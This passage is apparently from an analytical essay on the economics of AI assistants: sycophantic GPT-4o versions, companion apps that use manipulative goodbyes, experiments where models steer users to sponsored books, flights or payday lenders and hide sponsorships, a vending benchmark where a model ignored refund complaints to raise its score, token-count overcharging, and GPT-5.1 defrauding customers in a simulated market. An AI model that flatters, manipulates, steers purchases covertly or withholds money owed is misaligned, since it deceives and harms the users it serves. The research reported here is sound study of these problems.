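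OpenAI knew more about the problem when it restored GG. Its chief executive had already publicly called the recent versions too sycophantic, yet the company made GG, one of those versions, the default again for hundreds of millions of people. This is close to measuring a fault and shipping the product anyway, though OpenAI has published no sycophancy score for GG. The company reportedly restored GG to keep its better mathematics and coding, not to profit from flattery.

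When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August, it knew about the model's history of flattery too, but so did many of the customers who had asked for its return. That made the decision less deceptive than the release of HH, even though OpenAI knew more by then.

The episode also fits the idea that a little deception is more profitable than a lot. HH flattered so heavily that users noticed within days. GG had been in use for about a month before HH and seems to have provoked no comparable backlash.

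### Keeping users who want to leave

OpenAI's managers treated return visits as a sign that people valued the product. Research on companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, shows that apps can also keep people by manipulating them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model chat with six such apps and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, as in "I exist solely for you", and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, did none of this, so the technology does not make such manipulation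 unavoidable.

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. If the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative tactics increased engagement, but enjoyment did not explain any of the increases. People stayed out of curiosity, or replied because they were annoyed. A company that looked only at time spent would have counted the extra time as success, even though, among 250 participants who sent at least one more message after a manipulative farewell, 75% repeated that they wanted to go.

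A further experiment tested whether such tactics would drive customers away. Its 1,137 participants read an exchange with an imaginary app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it and to criticise it to others. After a neutral farewell, the ratings averaged 46 for leaving and 35 for criticising. They rose to 74 and 67 when the chatbot pretended to grab the user by the arm, and to 70 and 62 when it begged the user to stay. Promising one more thing, the tactic that had kept people longest, did not significantly increase either rating.

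This result counts against the hope that users will punish manipulation, since the most effective tactic was also one of the safest for the firm. However, the evidence that the tactic avoids a backlash is weaker than the evidence that it increases engagement, because participants judged a single message from an app they had never used. Someone who heard the same promise every evening might well tire of it. Longer conversations would also earn the company money only if they led to more advertising or renewals.

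### Whether users are getting what they want

One argument that flattery serves users is that they choose it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that most participants, when offered several styles of answer, chose sycophantic AI because it made them feel most understood, not because of the quality of its advice. Feeling understood is a real benefit, and a company that insisted on bluntness could reasonably be accused of imposing its own taste.

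The campaign to keep GPT-4o also suggests that some people valued the model for more than its praise. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). Other users wrote that they had spent a long time adapting their work to the model's quirks, or objected to losing the choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions before the model's final retirement in February 2026. OpenAI reported that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, but people without a subscription could not choose it, so the figure may understate how many people wanted it.

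Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment provides the best evidence that sycophantic advice can still be useful. About 1,500 Americans made decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first stated which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to an AI about as flattering as commercial models. On average, 62% of the considerations the AI raised supported the user's leaning.

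After users received this slanted advice, the gap between people with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and users became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow, as it should have if users had taken the advice at face value. The gap probably shrank because even a flattering assistant supplies facts and objections that the user had not considered, and because many users allow for some bias.

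This shows that a flattering assistant can be better than none, but a company that finds flattery in its product is choosing between a more and a less flattering assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann found that additional flattery removed most of the benefit. When they told the AI to help users feel confident in their leaning, the gap shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from no effect. They did not test an assistant less sycophantic than the commercial standard, so it is only a plausible guess that one would help people more.

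Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not want the additional flattery either. They rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. The last difference was only marginally significant, but the choice had real consequences, because the researchers acted on the answers of a randomly chosen 1% of participants. Cheng and colleagues' participants did prefer sycophancy, but that study compared affirmation with disapproval in personal quarrels, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it, mostly in economic decisions. People may like some affirmation but dislike too much.

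The backlash against HH fits this pattern, but the A/B test does not, since users preferred HH there. Perhaps those who complained were a vocal minority whose dislike disappeared in the average. Or perhaps flattery works only while each person believes it. A user who reads that their business plan is brilliant has no reason to object until they see ChatGPT praise a stranger's soggy cereal. The available data can't settle which explanation is right. If the second is, users preferred HH in the A/B test partly because they didn't know how readily it praised everyone.

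Some harms also don't show up in users' preferences. When a flattered user decides not to apologise after a quarrel, the other person is harmed too but doesn't rate the conversation. Users themselves may not notice slow changes. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social contacts, which few people would blame on a pleasant chatbot.

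A small number of people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 such cases, in which nine people went to hospital and three died. OpenAI faces wrongful-death lawsuits over such cases, and states have sued it too. Case reports cannot show how many of these crises would have happened without ChatGPT. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because lonely or troubled people use ChatGPT more.

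Whether flattery gives users what they want depends largely on what they think they are getting. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest, even when it only echoed their views. They wanted an independent opinion and did not get one, even if they liked the answer. A subscriber who knew GPT-4o's reputation and chose it for its warmth has a much better claim to have got what they wanted.

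## Assistants that earn money by steering purchases

Flattery earns money from the users who enjoy it. When an assistant steers purchases, a third party such as an airline, hotel or lender pays the assistant's owner, and the user may not know about the payment. Human advisers who work on commission have the same conflict of interest, and economists developed a theory of it long before chatbots began selling products.

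### How a commission affects advice

*Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) models a firm that sells a product through a salesperson, who finds customers and advises them on whether it suits them. The firm can't observe how well the salesperson does either task, only whether a sale took place and, sometimes, a complaint afterwards. A commission encourages the salesperson to look for customers, but also tempts the salesperson to recommend the product to people it doesn't suit.

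Suppose each attempt to find a customer costs the salesperson $20 in effort, half of the attempts find someone, and the product suits half of those people. Only one attempt in four leads to a suitable sale, so the commission must be at least $80 to make the effort worthwhile. The salesperson could also earn that $80 by selling to unsuitable customers. To discourage this, the firm pays a salary even to a salesperson who sells nothing, and withholds all pay when a complaint exposes a bad sale. If complaints expose half of the bad sales, the salary must be $80. If they expose only one in five, it must be $320, because a salesperson who makes a bad sale has an 80% chance of keeping $400 in salary and commission, an average of $320, which the salary for selling nothing has to match.

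Honest advice is most expensive for the firm when customers rarely find out that they bought the wrong product. In the full model, the salesperson has only a rough idea of which customers the product suits, and the firm's pay scheme determines how sure the salesperson must be before recommending it. The firm sets this standard so low that it loses money on the least suitable sales after paying penalties, because a stricter standard would cost even more in pay. Higher penalties, better detection, and having different people find and advise customers all raise the standard. It falls when customers become harder to find, for example because of new competitors, since the salesperson then needs a larger commission.

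An AI assistant doesn't need a salary to turn a customer away. A firm that sells through one is closer to the owner-run business that Inderst and Ottaviani use for comparison, which recommends a product whenever it expects to profit from the sale. Take a booking site that earns a $30 commission on a hotel room and has no other costs. Let ρ be the average cost to the site of an unsuitable booking, including compensation, fines and lost custom. This is the pS + qR of the earlier condition, counted per bad booking. Recommending the hotel pays if

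30 > ρ × (the chance that the hotel is unsuitable)

If ρ is $100, the site gains by recommending the hotel to anyone for whom that chance is below 30%. If ρ is $40, the limit rises to 75%, and if ρ is less than $30, the site gains by recommending the hotel to everyone.

In the model, an owner-run business gives better advice than one with salespeople who face the same penalties, so replacing salespeople with software could improve advice. Doing so also makes bad advice more clearly the firm's own choice, because the firm writes the assistant's instructions. However, a firm that trained its assistant to maximise completed sales would recreate the problem it had with salespeople, because the training reward would work like a commission. A bad sale would count against the assistant only if the customer complained or returned the product.

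The model also assumes that customers can't see the commission but correctly guess how good the advice is. If they expect bad advice, they pay less, so the firm gains by committing itself to penalties or by credibly publishing its pay scheme. Customers who don't suspect a commission won't pay less, and the firm loses that reason for restraint. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, found that when several product makers compete to pay the same adviser, compulsory disclosure and caps on commissions can have unintended effects on welfare.

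### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered studies of 2,012 American e-book readers, in which most shoppers did not suspect any steering. Each participant chose one book from 5,495 Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chat with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a participant choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

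The search page listed sponsored books first. One version of the chat did too, but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three warned participants and labelled the sponsored titles. In another, the researchers also told the model to hide what it was doing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
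|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Moving from search to chat did not significantly change what people chose, but instructing the assistant to persuade them did. Labels did not significantly weaken this effect, which matters for the later question of whether the law should require them.

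The models rarely made false statements. They praised the sponsored books, tied them to the reader's tastes and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model did more to play down the alternatives, and this predicted their choices better than praise did. The study did not vary these tactics separately, so it can't establish that they caused the choices, but the pattern is a clear case of steering by emphasis and omission.

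After choosing, participants could keep the book or exchange it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version had only about 400 participants, so the study could easily have missed a fall of five percentage points in the share who kept the book. Persuasion also changed the choices of only about 39% of participants. Even if those people had been ten percentage points less likely to keep their book, the overall share would have fallen by only about four.

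Buyers might also have remained content for a simpler reason. The researchers drew the sponsored books at random from those that matched the reader's request, so they should have been about as suitable as the rest. Real advertisers decide for themselves whether to pay for a recommendation. If those with the highest margins can pay most, steering will tend to cost buyers more than it did here.

When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted and offered the exchange again, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion versions. Most of those who had kept a book still wanted it, but the drop shows that some people valued their choice less once they knew the book had been promoted to them.

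An assistant that hid its sales pitch produced about 20 fewer sponsored choices per 100 customers than one that persuaded openly, but the share of customers who noticed any bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%. On these figures, a firm paid by commission would prefer the subtle version only if each customer who noticed led to the loss of more than about 2.7 sponsored sales. A bookshop with regular customers could well lose that many, but a firm that sells each customer one mortgage probably wouldn't unless customers told others.

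### A flight at twice the price

In the book experiment, the researchers ordered the models to sell. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as the assistant of a flight-booking site and encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines, but didn't require it. A traveller who didn't know what flights existed asked for a recommendation, and the model could suggest a sponsored flight or a comparable one at about half the price.

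Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Models recommended it more often to travellers who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). A booking site that licensed Grok 4.1 Fast instead of Claude Opus 4.5 could nearly triple its rate of sponsored recommendations without changing its instructions.

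In a second test, the traveller asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. The models again mostly told the truth, and Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the least willing to recommend the more expensive flight, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

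A site that wants its assistant to give honest advice would have to test whether telling it to put customers first works. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when the researchers told them to serve only the customer. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often whichever side they were told to serve, often more than 90% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests in May 2026 on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternative $500 to $700, so following the advice would have cost a traveller about $750 extra, which is more than a mild harm. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. The exact rate depends on how one classifies the replies. The 46.9% comes from GPT-4o, the judge in both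 studies, but two other judging models put the rate at 65% and 71% for the same replies.

In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction to favour sponsors but, unlike the salesperson in economic theory, barely responded to the size of the commission. Maier and colleagues told the model what commission the site would earn and how much money the traveller had. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed its recommendations, while raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points. If other models behave similarly, it is the firm that responds to the commission, when it decides what to tell the assistant.

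Some recommendations would have done serious harm. In one part of Wu and colleagues' study, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the prompt encouraged the models to promote payday lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit. Every model in this part except Claude Opus 4.5 recommended one at least 60% of the time. In the replication, the two OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender favourably or neutrally in nearly all of 200 replies, according to a keyword count that could include a few warnings.

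A gentle commercial hint doesn't always have an effect. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, asked a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, to question simulated shoppers before a separate program recommended one of two products. Telling the model to stay helpful, while mentioning that the platform would benefit from one product, changed none of the 40 final choices. The sponsored product was chosen 40% of the time with or without the hint.

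When Li explicitly told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the sponsored share rose to 70%. For example, suppose the sponsored headphones are the comfortable pair, but the shopper cares most about a quality other than comfort or battery life. The model might ask which of those two matters more. The shopper truthfully answers "comfort", and the recommendation follows from that answer, although the program making it has no information about who the sponsor is. Another model checked whether the recommendations fitted the conversations in 20 of the biased cases and approved them all. The test was small and used artificial shoppers, but it shows how an assistant could steer a purchase before recommending anything.

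### What a suspicious user can do

In the flight replication, Maier and colleagues tested a defence that any user could try. They added a sentence to the traveller's message asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models.

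The table may explain only part of the reduction, because the sentence also included an instruction to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table reduced the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, with rates of 20.1% and 16.5%. Users seem to protect themselves best by saying exactly how the assistant should choose. That is easy with flights, where price matters a great deal and appears on the page, but a reader looking for a good novel has no comparable figure to choose by.

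The defence also requires users to have a reason to suspect bias. Fewer than one in four participants in the unlabelled persuasion versions of the book experiment noticed any, so few would have thought to ask for a table. A firm can therefore lose commissions from sophisticated users and still profit from steering naive ones. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison services to limit the damage, as they did for air fares. However, they doubt that either comparison sites or better-informed users would help a person in financial distress who has just been recommended a payday loan.

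### Advertising in ChatGPT

Researchers wrote the instructions in all of these experiments. The results show what assistants can do if a company asks them to steer purchases, but they aren't evidence that any company has asked. ChatGPT is the largest commercial test of advertising in an assistant, and OpenAI says it keeps the ads separate from the answers.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would place ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers for American users of the free service and of Go, its $8-a-month subscription (Fortune, 2026). Within six weeks of launch, the trial's annualised revenue, which is the current pace of earnings extended over a full year, had passed $100 million (Reuters, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*, 2026). By 31 August, annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, and OpenAI was selling ads in more than 40 countries.

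According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI told investors in the spring to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, when it hopes to have 2.75 billion weekly users. That would be about $36 a year per weekly user, up from less than a dollar at the August rate. Even the 2026 target was demanding. If the annual rate never exceeded $1 billion before September, OpenAI would have needed to average almost $6 billion a year over the last four months to reach it. If revenue does reach the level projected for 2030, a slant that raised it by 5% would bring in $5 billion a year, a hundred times as much as at the August rate, so the temptation should grow with the business.

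OpenAI promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also says that it always labels ads and keeps them separate from the answers, and that advertisers cannot see private conversations. The system that selects ads uses the current conversation and, in some countries, can also use a person's wider history with ChatGPT, depending on their settings. A user comparing running shoes may thus see an ad for running shoes below an answer that the advertiser did not affect. Such an ad is much closer to a magazine ad than to the persuasion in the book experiment.

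OpenAI still has some financial interest in what users do next, because most advertisers now pay by the click or aim for a result such as a purchase, so an ad earns more when the user acts on it. An answer that fully settles a question could give the user less reason to click. Wu and colleagues looked for an extreme form of this conflict by asking models to solve mathematics problems while a prompt encouraged them to promote paid study services. Every model tried to solve the problem every time. Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned a sponsor in 47% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.5 in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did. Companies may therefore have little reason to worry that assistants will withhold answers of their own accord, but none of these models had been trained with rewards for clicks.

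OpenAI has also begun to test ads that users can talk to. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, introduced Sponsored Agents, which users can question after clicking on the sponsoring business's ad. OpenAI is testing them with some American advertisers, according to a South Korean news report, *ChatGPT ads move beyond banners to "conversation"* (Choi, 2026). OpenAI labels the conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

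This arrangement uses separate assistants for selling and advising. Inderst and Ottaviani similarly found that a firm advises better when different people find customers and advise them, but the comparison is loose because their result comes from the cost of paying salespeople. A user who knows they are questioning a company's representative also has good reason to expect a sales pitch. The labelled version of the book experiment suggests that knowing this may not protect people much, but in that experiment a single assistant discussed both the sponsored books and their rivals. A Sponsored Agent represents one advertiser, and the user can return to ChatGPT for a second opinion. In August, before it announced the agents, OpenAI said its measures of trust had "remained strong" as advertising expanded, but it gave no figures.

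### Assistants that keep refunds

A business can also profit when its assistant denies customers money they are owed. In the best-known dispute over a chatbot and refunds, Air Canada's chatbot made the opposite mistake. It promised a refund policy that did not exist, as Wu and colleagues recount, and the airline eventually had to honour it.

Companies are more likely to hear about mistakes that favour the customer. A customer who was promised too much comes back to claim what was promised, while one who was wrongly refused may give up. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 mistakes of each kind, and the company hears about 90 of the generous ones and 20 of the harsh ones and corrects all of those. Of the 90 mistakes that remain, 80 favour the company. The chatbot now errs mostly in the company's favour, which is the pattern that separates deception from ordinary error, even though nobody there set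 out to cheat anyone.

An assistant that runs a business may also withhold refunds because doing so helps it meet its goal. Andon Labs tests models by having them run a simulated vending business and ranks them by their balance, which every refund reduces. Claude Opus 5 set a record on this test while ignoring customers' complaints. The balance alone can't show how much the unpaid refunds contributed to that record, or whether the same conduct would be profitable in a town where customers talk to each other.

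Tests of 18 models handling valid customer claims more clearly separate a model's own tendency to lie from the effect of its instructions. The models lied much more often when ordered to deny the claim, but they also lied without that order, so a company that never gave it would still have had a problem to find and fix.

A shop could remove the agent's incentive to refuse valid claims by subtracting every refund the shop owes from the agent's score, whether or not the agent pays it. The shop would have to check a sample of refused claims against its own rules, including claims from customers who never complained. It would then pay out more in refunds, so this remedy appeals mainly to a shop that expects to lose more from angry customers than it saves by refusing valid claims.

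## What happens when buyers cannot tell honest assistants from deceptive ones

A company that stops its assistant from misleading people loses commissions, pays more refunds or loses some of its users' approval. It could still gain overall if customers paid more for an honest product, but they would have to be able to recognise one. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, called it probably the most important contribution to the economics of information.

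### How bad products drive out good ones

"Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car and is too low for many owners of good ones, who keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. Economists call this adverse selection.

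In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, so buyers value the average car at 0.75p. Nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

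The same reasoning applies to assistants. Suppose an honest assistant is worth $100 a year to a buyer and costs $60 to supply, while a deceptive one is worth $40 and costs $30. The deceptive one might be cheaper because its maker skips the testing and retraining that would remove the deception, or because commissions cover part of the cost. If a share L of assistants is deceptive, and buyers know the share but not which ones, the average assistant is worth

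100(1 − L) + 40L = 100 − 60L

and buyers will pay no more than that. When a third of assistants are deceptive, the price can reach $80, and honest firms can still earn $20 per user. Once L passes two thirds, the price drops below $60 and honest firms leave. Only deceptive assistants remain, so buyers pay at most $40. Each user now gets a product that is worth $10 more than it costs to supply, instead of $40 more.

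Nothing in this example keeps L below two thirds. If the market has 100 firms of equal size, an honest firm that turns deceptive saves $30 per user but lowers the price by only 60 cents, because L rises by one percentage point. Each of the other 99 firms also loses 60 cents per user, which adds up to $59.40 for every user the first firm has. Akerlof noted that the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the seller that provides it. The cost of dishonesty therefore includes the honest business it destroys as well as the money that cheated customers lose.

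However, buyers can identify some deceptive assistants by their price. No honest firm in the example can afford to charge less than $60, so an assistant that costs $45 must be deceptive. A higher price does not show that an assistant is honest, because deceptive firms can charge it too.

### Where assistants differ from used cars

Buyers in Akerlof's model know the average quality of what is on sale, but users of assistants may overestimate or underestimate it. Suppose 80% of assistants are deceptive but buyers believe that 20% are. They will pay up to $88 for products worth $52 on average. At that price, honest firms earn $28 per user and have no reason to leave, while deceptive firms earn $58. Buyers lose an average of $36 a year, without a market collapse to alert them to the problem.

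Price competition would change who benefits from deception. *Asymmetric Information*, a textbook chapter, describes an insect repellent that doesn't work. Buyers lose everything they pay for it, but the sellers make no profit because competition drives the price down. Unsuspecting buyers would take a deceptive $45 assistant for a bargain. Honest firms couldn't match that price, so deceptive firms would drive them out, perhaps while the market was growing.

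Excessive suspicion is also harmful. If only 20% of assistants are deceptive but buyers believe that 70% are, they will pay at most $58, and honest firms will leave the market even though most assistants are honest. Whether buyers more often trust too much or too little probably depends on the product. Most shoppers in the sponsored-book experiment missed the unlabelled sales pitch, so they had no reason to discount the advice.

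Many people use an assistant for free, so their suspicion can't lower the price they pay. Someone who thinks the average free assistant is worth $52 instead of $100 will still use it. Their distrust costs the firm money only if they use the assistant less, and so see fewer ads, or decide against a paid plan. An honest firm funded by advertising can't charge free users more for its honesty.

A used car also stays much the same after the sale, but a company can change an assistant overnight, as OpenAI did when it released HH. A user who chooses an honest assistant therefore has no guarantee that it will stay honest. Economists call the risk of harmful hidden actions moral hazard. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, expect markets for AI agents to suffer from both hidden quality and moral hazard, because clients can see neither how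 good an agent is nor what it does after they hire it.

The biggest difference from the used-car market is that every car buyer wants the good car, while users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering model. Suppose a user values a flattering assistant at $110 when choosing it, but it turns out to be worth only $40 to them over the year. Telling a car buyer which car is the lemon solves the problem, but telling this user which assistant flatters may not, because they like the flattery. To correct this mistaken preference, they would need to learn how the flattery affects their decisions.

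One way to separate the two problems is to tell people about the deception and see whether they choose differently. In the book experiment, only a minority of those who had kept a promoted book changed their minds after learning of the deception, so hidden information explained only some of the choices.

### Three ways to cheat a customer who never finds out

Used-car drivers eventually discover their cars' faults, and as they talk, buyers can form a fair idea of average quality. Buyers of what Darby and Karni called credence goods don't learn about faults this way, so a wrong belief about average quality can persist.

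Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three kinds of fraud in such markets. One is undertreatment, in which the customer needs an elaborate service but gets a simple one that is not enough. For example, a tenant asks an assistant to review a lease thoroughly, but it skims the document and misses a clause. Flattery is often undertreatment too, because a user who needed criticism gets praise.

In overtreatment, a customer who needs a simple service gets an elaborate one that isn't worth the extra cost. An agent that charges by the length of its output might answer a yes-or-no question with a ten-page report. Overcharging means providing the simple service but billing for the elaborate one, as when a provider answers with a small, cheap model and charges for its best one.

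Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources. Overcharging at first only moves money from the customer to the seller, but it becomes wasteful if high bills lead people to put off repairs or check-ups they need.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can keep sellers honest if customers are alike, it is efficient for the same seller to diagnose and fix the problem, and customers can either verify which service they received or hold the seller liable if it was inadequate. The market for AI assistants meets these conditions poorly. Users differ widely in what they need, and few can see which model produced an answer or how much work it did.

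### Billing for text that a model never produced

Businesses that connect their software to a language model usually pay by the token, a piece of text that can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The provider counts the tokens, and the customer can't check the count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider could exploit this. If a model produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

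A provider could make such fraud harder by publishing the probabilities the model used to choose each token. Many providers let a model choose only among the most likely tokens, which together make up a set share of the probability, such as 95%. A customer who saw the probabilities could challenge a token from outside that group. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that would pass this check is NP-hard, so no known method finds it efficiently in every case.

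A dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some tokens and reports the higher count if the result is plausible, or the true count if it isn't. They tested it on answers to 600 real prompts, using small open models. With one Llama model limited to the most likely tokens that together made up 99% of the probability, the program inflated the count by up to 11.2%. This fell to 1.8% at a 95% limit and 0.28% at 90%. The extra revenue exceeded the computing cost of the check, but the method worked only at settings that make a model's output more varied, such as those common in creative writing.

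Competition could make the problem worse. A provider that inflates its token count by 11.2% can advertise a price per token about 10% below an honest rival's and earn the same from each answer. Customers who compare prices per token will choose the dishonest provider.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character, because splitting a word into more tokens doesn't change its length. They prove that, if every character costs the same, no other scheme that adds up a price for each token removes the incentive to split words. When they set the price per character to preserve a provider's average profit margin, more than 92% of the Llama model's answers remained profitable. The exceptions tended to be in non-English languages, whose text takes more tokens. Charging by the character prevents this form of overcharging but not overtreatment, because a provider could still make its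 answers needlessly long.

The study shows an opportunity for fraud but includes no allegation that any company has used it. An outsider with access to the model may also be able to catch a cheat fairly easily. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that a trusted auditor could use to reliably identify a dishonest provider after about 70 queries.

### A market run by AI agents

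*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested all three kinds of fraud by having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both sides of a credence-goods market. Each market had four sellers and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a serious or a minor problem, and only the sellers knew which. One treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only minor problems, while the other cost 6 and fixed both. A cure was worth 10 to the customer, who had to pay even if the treatment failed. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and customers then chose a seller or stayed away and received 1.6.

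Without any rules, a selfish seller does best by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. Customers who foresee this expect a cure only half the time, which is worth 5 on average, so they should pay no more than 3.4. Prices had to be whole numbers, so economic theory predicts a price of 3 and no cures for serious problems.

If customers can verify the treatment, theory predicts that sellers will be honest. Sellers would charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They would earn 1 either way, so they would have no reason to choose the wrong treatment, and the total income of buyers and sellers would double from 12 to 24.

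GPT-5.1 did not behave as predicted. In 50 one-time markets without rules, sellers with no stated goal and sellers told to maximise their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. That price averaged 7 or 8, and no customers came. Sellers told to care only about fairness mostly planned to be honest, but they attracted no customers either. At their average prices of 4 and 8, honest treatment would have left a customer with 4 on average, compared with 1.6 for staying away. This is close to Akerlof's result, because honest sellers lost trade that would have benefited both sides.

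Sellers told to maximise the total payoff attracted customers only by charging so little that they lost money. A liability rule that forced sellers to solve the customer's problem brought every customer into the market, whatever the sellers' goal, although selfish sellers still overcharged them.

Erlei and Meub then ran 16-round markets and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had people play the same game. The table covers markets where customers could not recognise a seller from one round to the next. Undertreatment is the share of serious problems that received the cheap treatment, and efficiency is the share of the possible gain from trade that the market achieved.

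| Sellers | Undertreatment, no rules | Efficiency, no rules | Undertreatment, verifiable treatment | Efficiency, verifiable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 47% | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 50% | 97% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 89% | 0.2% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 87% | 3% | 95% |

Verification made people more honest and their market more efficient. GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal kept cheating under verification, and their market became much less efficient. The AI customers looked for low prices and ignored which treatment was more profitable for the seller, even though in theory this is the clue they should use. The effects of verification are clear within each group, but the efficiency of the two groups is not directly comparable, because human sellers also received a payment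 when they had no customers.

The market survived repeated trade instead of collapsing as Akerlof described. As prices fell over the first few rounds, most customers began to buy, and the fraud continued. Without rules, customers of sellers with no stated goal earned an average of 1.61 per round, almost exactly what they would have received by staying away.

When customers could recognise individual sellers, undertreatment fell from 99.8% to 87% among sellers with no stated goal, but it did not fall among those told to maximise their own payoff. Customers of these payoff-maximising sellers earned a total of 55 over the 16 rounds, compared with 160 when sellers were anonymous. They would have earned about 102 if they had all stayed away.

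These results come from a single model playing a role, and other models may behave differently. All the sellers in each market had the same goal, so the experiment could not show whether deceptive sellers would drive out honest ones. In an earlier experiment with human customers, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), honest sellers won business from selfish ones by handing their decisions to a language model whose goal the customers could see. When customers could not see the goal, they trusted AI sellers less than human ones.

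### Does a lemons market in assistants exist?

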